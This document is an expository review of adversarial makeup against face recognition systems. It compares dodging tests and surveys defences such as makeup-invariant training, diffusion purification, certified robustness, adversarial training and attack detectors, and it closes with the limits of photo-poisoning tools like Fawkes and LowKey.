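Many dodging tests compare an altered photograph with its original. A company that collects pictures of Ana may never have that original, but it may have nine others, which are less similar to the altered one in pose, light and expression. In one of Croft and colleagues' settings, the attack did almost nothing, and the altered photographs had a similarity of 0.99 with their originals. Their average similarity with nine other photographs of the same person was only 0.47.

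A gallery makes up for this by giving the system several chances, because one match is enough to identify Ana. Suppose her protected picture has a 90% chance of escaping a match with each of nine photographs. If the comparisons were independent, it would escape all nine only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the time. They aren't independent, because they all involve the same altered picture. But at a fixed threshold, the chance of escaping all nine can't be higher than the chance of escaping any one of them, so the gallery is at least as hard a test as any single photograph in it.

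More photographs of each person also give strangers more chances to match, so the threshold has to rise to keep the false-accept rate at 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested 142 people from CelebA-HQ, each with one to nine other photographs. For IR152 on whole images, the threshold had to rise from 0.228 with one photograph to 0.296 with four and 0.322 with nine.

| MI-FGSM dodging success | Own original | Gallery, one match is enough |
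|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 74.7% | 92.1% |
| Aligned crop | 37.2% | 64.6% |

With recalibrated thresholds, dodging succeeded more often against the gallery than against the original, because the original is unusually easy to match and the gallery's higher threshold also helps the attacker. So a gallery isn't automatically harder for the attacker than the test most papers use, though it is closer to what a photo-search company would do. The results also need a baseline of unaltered photographs, some of which would miss the higher threshold too. Alignment still reduced the attack's success by 27.5 points against the gallery, so the loss isn't a side effect of comparing each picture with its own original. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran this test only on noise-type attacks, not on AMT-GAN or DiffAM.

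## Defences against adversarial makeup

A face recogniser that makeup could not mislead would stop an impostor at a gate. It would also identify someone who had added makeup to her photographs to avoid being identified. Researchers have tested most defences on ordinary makeup, faint noise or other kinds of edit, so their value against computed makeup is largely inferred.

### Training a recogniser to ignore makeup

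Wang and colleagues designed FM2u-Net to recognise people wearing ordinary makeup. They had too few photographs of the same person with and without makeup, so they generated more. For each face, the method finds a similar-looking one, and a generator swaps an eye or the mouth between the two, including any makeup. A cycle loss trains the generator so that swapping the parts back restores both originals. Another loss, which CycleGAN lacks, compares the faces' embeddings before and after the swap to check that identity is preserved. A second network then learns to recognise people from the whole face, each eye and the mouth, and how much weight to give each.

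The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly when one photograph has makeup and the other does not. BLAN removes the makeup first.

| Test set | ArcFace | BLAN | FM2u-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-501 | 93.67 | 94.80 | 98.12 |
| M-203 | 92.39 | 92.30 | 94.34 |
| FAM | 88.52 | 88.10 | 90.43 |

Half the pairs show different people, so guessing would score 50%. The lead on M-501 is solid, but M-203 has only 203 same-person pairs, and a two-point difference there could be due to chance.

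All three test sets contain only ordinary makeup. Heatmaps suggest that FM2u-Net relies more on the cheeks, nose and forehead than a standard network does, which might help against an attack confined to the eyes, such as Adv-Makeup. This would probably help less against AMT-GAN, which recolours the skin as well. An attacker with a copy of FM2u-Net could also compute makeup for the areas it relies on.

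When the team generated training faces with CycleGAN instead of their own generator, accuracy on M-501 fell to 87.89%, below the 95.22% they got with no synthetic faces. They found more noise and deformed features in CycleGAN's images, which may have taught the recogniser the wrong things.

### Removing the makeup before matching

BLAN uses GANs to remove makeup from a face image before passing it to the recogniser. It did no better than ArcFace on two of the three test sets, although ArcFace had the advantage of being retrained on the synthetic faces. The image doesn't show what the makeup covers, so any makeup-removal network has to generate it. If foundation hides a mole, the network may generate skin without one, which changes the face again.

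The best evidence on computer-generated makeup comes from RMT-GAN, whose recovery network brought matches to the target back to about their original level. Liu and colleagues trained that network for the owner's use, but an outsider could run any publicly available makeup tool on their own photographs and train a remover on thousands of before-and-after pairs.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, tested this kind of reversal on Chameleon, which protects photographs with a faint pattern. CycleGAN, trained without matched pairs of images, weakened the protection, and a method trained on pairs weakened it further. They did not test makeup, where the remover has to undo much larger changes.

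### Purification with diffusion models

A purifier tries to erase the attack without knowing what it looks like. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the standard example for images. It adds some random noise to the picture, then uses a pretrained diffusion model to remove it:

*x*_noisy = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · ε

Here ε is random noise and *a* lies between 0 and 1. With a smaller *a*, the noise hides more of the attack but also more of the face. The model replaces the hidden detail with detail typical of natural pictures, which is unlikely to include the attack's pattern.

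Makeup is harder to hide with noise. Suppose the noise shifts each pixel's brightness by about 40 levels, and eye shadow darkens a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 48. Averaged over the patch's 400 pixels, the noise largely cancels out and changes the average brightness by only about 2 levels. The eye shadow remains detectable, and because real people wear eye shadow, the model is unlikely to remove it.

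*StyleAT* compares how defences perform against two attacks. DiffPrivate edits faces with a diffusion model and hides faint noise among its visible changes. BoundStyle, the paper's own attack, changes things like age, pose and lighting through StyleGAN's latent code and shows little sign of hidden noise. The defence DiffPure raised the share of faces recognised by up to 36.6 percentage points against DiffPrivate, but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. Simple filters such as blurring and JPEG compression raised it by at most 6 points against BoundStyle.

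Purification may or may not work against adversarial makeup. Several experiments suggest that generators hide detail along with the makeup, and a purifier might remove that detail. But AMT-GAN and DiffAM lost little effectiveness when researchers shifted the sampling points by half a pixel, so their attacks may not be very fragile. Running DiffPure on their images would be an easy test. Some protection methods, including the one by Salar and colleagues, are designed to survive purification.

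The survey of physical attacks by Wang and colleagues describes DIFFender, a more targeted purifier for patches such as stickers. It denoises the picture several times, finds the region where the results differ and repaints only that region. This method suits a sticker with a clear boundary better than blended makeup.

### Why guarantees against small changes do not cover makeup

The certified defence that Kakizaki and Yoshida compared with their edits, randomised smoothing, guarantees its answer only within a certain radius. For noise of standard deviation σ, the radius is

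*R* = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

*p*_A and *p*_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 64 steps and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is about 150.

If lipstick changes 3% of a 112-pixel colour crop by 80 steps, the total change has a size of about 2,700, eighteen times the radius. Covering that change at the same probabilities would take noise of about 1,150 steps, which would make the face unrecognisable because the pixel scale only runs to 255.

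A better defence of the same type could not solve the problem either. If a guarantee covers every change of size *R* around both Ana's photograph and Bea's, the two photographs must be more than 2*R* apart, or some picture between them would need two different answers. AMT-GAN's makeup typically changes pixel values by about 27 steps. A guarantee of that size for everyone would require any two people's photographs to differ by more than 54 steps (root mean square), and two portraits taken in similar light can easily be closer than that. Pixel distance is the wrong measure because a change of lipstick can alter pixel values more than a change of person does.

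Other certified defences protect against any change inside a patch of limited size. In principle this could include eye shadow, but these methods typically ignore or mask parts of the picture, and the eyes are among the most informative parts of a face. Full-face makeup leaves no unaltered part of the face for them to use. Wang and colleagues' survey notes that certified defences have seen little use in face recognition. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports that its generated faces exposed weaknesses even in a recogniser with certified robustness to small perturbations.

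### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts attacks into the recogniser's own training. For parameters θ, a loss ℓ and a set Δ of permitted changes, it looks for

min_θ E[max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(θ, *x* + δ)]

In adversarial training, the inner step finds the most damaging permitted change to an image, and the outer step adjusts the recogniser to withstand it. The permitted changes, Δ, are usually faint noise. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) reports that such training often lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs because it distorts the embedding space, and that defensive add-ons can overfit to particular attacks.

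*StyleAT* trains on BoundStyle's edits instead of noise. It runs three steps of the attack on each training picture, because the full thirty would take too long. Three losses train the recogniser to match people in unaltered photographs, in edited ones, and in edited ones with faint noise added. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs from LFW that one recogniser still matched when the attacker had full access to both the recogniser and its defence. DOA is a defence trained on adversarial patches. The last column shows how often people correctly matched such pairs in a separate study, which had 181 participants and also used a second dataset.

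| Edit strength | No defence | DOA | StyleAT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 | about 85 |
| 1 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 64.8 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 84.3 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 35.4 | 50.7 | 33.2 |

The defence helps without any loss on unaltered photographs. At strength 3, however, the attack still succeeds about half the time, and on the second dataset the gain shrinks to less than one point. If two-thirds of people no longer think the pictures show the same person (last column), the attack has partly changed the face, and a recogniser's failure to match it is unsurprising.

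Robustness to small changes again did not carry over. DOA made the recogniser slightly worse against BoundStyle at the higher strengths. Adding faint noise to StyleAT's training improved results against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, but changed results against BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction.

None of these edits was adversarial makeup. Training a recogniser on such makeup seems feasible, since AMT-GAN takes less than a second to edit each picture, but each generator has learned to mislead a fixed set of surrogate models. The generator would have to be retrained as the recogniser improved, or the recogniser might learn to resist only the makeup that the original generator produces.

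### Detecting makeup meant to deceive

A system could keep its recogniser unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious faces. The detector can't reject everyone who wears makeup, so it has to distinguish deceptive makeup from ordinary makeup.

In *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020) studied how to detect makeup used for impersonation. They first measured the threat using YouTube makeup transformations collected by Chen and colleagues. A commercial system matched 17% of the made-up faces to the people they imitated at a false-accept rate of 1%, and 6% at a rate of 0.1%.

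One detector compares the face at the camera with the stored photograph of the person the user claims to be. It subtracts one embedding from the other, and a classifier judges whether the difference is typical of two pictures of the same person or of an impersonation. For training, its developers created 3,290 artificial attacks by warping a face towards the shape of the target's face and using a GAN to copy the target's makeup.

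| What the detector uses | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Difference between ArcFace embeddings | 0.7% |
| Difference between FaceNet embeddings | 3.3% |
| Positions of facial landmarks | 16.4% |
| Depth estimated from the photographs | 21.9% |
| Skin texture | 33.8% |
| ArcFace embedding of the camera picture alone | 38.8% |

The result in the last row is close to guessing, so detection depends on the stored photograph. This limits the method to impersonation, because someone evading a watchlist claims no identity and there is no particular photograph to compare.

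An error rate of 0.7% is good but can still produce many false alarms. If 100 of a million travellers were impostors, the system would catch about 99 of them and stop about 7,000 innocent people. That may be acceptable at a border, where a false alarm only means that an officer takes a look.

The test used makeup that skilled people applied to resemble someone else. Adversarial makeup could be harder to detect because it is computed to bring the wearer's embedding closer to the target's, and the detector uses differences between those same embeddings. An attacker could also add the detector to the attack loss, so that the makeup is optimized to evade it.

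*Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (Taraghi, Aghaei and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a detector that needs no stored photograph, so it could also flag people trying to avoid being recognised. It examines seven regions of the face separately and gives more weight to the regions that a full-face network scores as most informative. In tests on 853 images of disguises and 719 of undisguised people, it missed 6.8% of the disguises and wrongly flagged 11.1% of the undisguised faces.

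That is far better than 38.8%, but the task was different. Many of the disguises included latex or silicone as well as cosmetics, and none was adversarial makeup. The two classes also came partly from different sources, and many of the disguises were from makeup artists' Instagram pages, so the detector may have learned some differences between the photographs themselves. It did worse on blurred, dark or compressed images, which are common in surveillance video.

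### Depth sensors, more cameras and human checks

Makeup can use shading to make a nose look narrower, but it doesn't change the nose's shape. A camera that measures depth should therefore expose an impersonator whose face differs in shape from the target's. It could also recognise a dodger if the system has a depth scan of that person on file, but passports and watchlists usually contain only flat photographs. A simpler depth check that only distinguishes a real head from a printed picture would not help, because the wearer's head is real.

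Rathgeb and colleagues estimated depth from ordinary photographs, where shading can mislead the estimate, so the poor result for depth in their table is not evidence against depth sensors. They also cite work showing that measuring how skin reflects different wavelengths reliably detects even silicone masks, but this does not establish whether the method would detect a thin layer of eye shadow.

Extra cameras or recognisers help only if the system combines their results in a way that suits the threat. Suppose makeup dodges each of two recognisers half the time, independently. The wearer escapes 25% of the time if one match is enough to raise an alert, but 75% of the time if both must match. An impersonator who fools each recogniser 20% of the time, again independently, succeeds in 36% of attempts if one match is enough and 4% if both are required. A watchlist should therefore accept a match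 from either recogniser, and an access gate should require both.

In practice, different recognisers do not fail independently, because attacks transfer between them. In the corridor test by Guetta and colleagues, neither camera raised an alert for anybody in adversarial makeup, but both fed the same recogniser, so the test provides little evidence about a system with two different recognisers. Video also shows body shape and gait, which makeup does not change. Wei and colleagues point out that surveillance systems can use these as well as the face.

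A human check is mainly a defence against impersonation. Computed makeup is supposed to leave the wearer recognisable, so an officer who compares her with the target's photograph should notice that they are different people. The officer may still make mistakes, as participants in the *StyleAT* study did with about 15% of unaltered pairs. In a dodging attack, if the system raises no alert, the officer doesn't know whose photograph to compare her with.

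### A fixed photograph and a replaceable recogniser

An attacker at a face recognition gate needs the makeup to work only once, while someone who posts a photograph of herself needs it to work for as long as anyone might want to identify her.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that a related type of protection, called poisoning, is hopeless. People use Fawkes or LowKey to add noise to their pictures before posting them. The noise corrupts the data that a company's system learns from, so the system should later fail to recognise an unaltered photograph of the same person. But the company chooses its recogniser after the pictures are posted, possibly years later, so the noise has to defeat every recogniser the company might ever use.

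The team tested this on photographs of 530 celebrities, treating 20 of them in turn as the user who alters all their online pictures. The recogniser misidentified unprotected users 8% of the time and protected users 55% to 77% of the time. The team then tried two ways to defeat the protection.

The first defence adapted the recogniser by running the public tools on other people's photographs and training it to give the altered and unaltered versions similar embeddings. The recogniser's error rate for protected users fell to that of the average user. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the attack cannot change in response. A separate detector identified altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

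The second was to wait. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the recogniser it was designed for. An update in April 2021 misled several more but failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against a recogniser the team built from CLIP. Users couldn't regain protection by switching tools, either. The new Fawkes alone defeated one recogniser every time, but when half of someone's pictures were altered by the old version and half by the new one, that recogniser made errors in only 6% of cases. Posting a single unaltered picture also greatly weakened the protection.

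### How far this applies to makeup

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues limit their argument to poisoning. They say the attacker has the advantage in evasion, where people alter the picture that the system is trying to identify, because the defender has to commit to a defence first. This is true of makeup worn past a camera, since the wearer can compute a new design against the current recogniser, at least if she has a good surrogate for it.

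A photograph with digital makeup is usually counted as evasion, but it differs because its owner can't adapt it to a new recogniser once it is online. It matters little whether the altered picture is the search image or is already in the database, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. The important difference is who has to commit first, and here it is again the person in the photograph. The same applies to worn makeup if somebody keeps the video and searches it again in five years.

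The argument therefore applies to posted makeup too, but the reported figures do not, because Fawkes and LowKey use noise, which a new recogniser might handle more easily than a repainted face. A detector would also have to look for traces of a particular generator, since ordinary makeup is so common. The closest evidence comes from *StyleAT*. When DiffPrivate computed its strongest edits against the defended version of one recogniser, that version matched 50.0% of the faces. When the edits were computed against the undefended version, that version matched only 38.0% of the faces, but the defended version matched 88.9%. A posted photograph corresponds to the second case. *StyleAT* concludes that its defended recognisers still recognise faces "protected" by such edits.

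*Protecting Facial Privacy*, which introduced AMT-GAN, argues that evasion suits ordinary users better than other approaches because they only have to change their own pictures, whatever the recogniser's settings. This is an advantage over poisoning, but it doesn't help once the recogniser has improved.

Zhang and colleagues go further in their survey of protective uses, arguing that networks trained by gradient descent have a lasting weakness. A decade of new designs has not removed it, so they expect this kind of protection to remain possible. They may well be right, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that their own CLIP recogniser is still open to new attacks. But a new attack protects only new photographs. Zhang and colleagues concede that a protector can't adjust a picture after releasing it, and that claims of protection most often fail against opponents who know about the method.

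In a third, technical reply, *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, Zhang and colleagues make the protective pattern depend on a secret key and train it against a network designed to restore the original picture. In their tests, the protection withstood CycleGAN, DiffPure and trained reversal better than Chameleon did. A different secret for each user could make it harder to train a recogniser on the tool's output. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised this idea as an open problem in 2021 and noted that it would still fail against someone who waits for a better recogniser.

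Some researchers conclude that people need laws against invasive face recognition more than they need better tools for altering their photos. They warn that these tools can do harm, because people who would otherwise have kept their photos offline might post them, believing they are protected. Even a perfect tool would come too late for most people, since a company can match a new photo of them against unaltered ones that were online before these tools existed.
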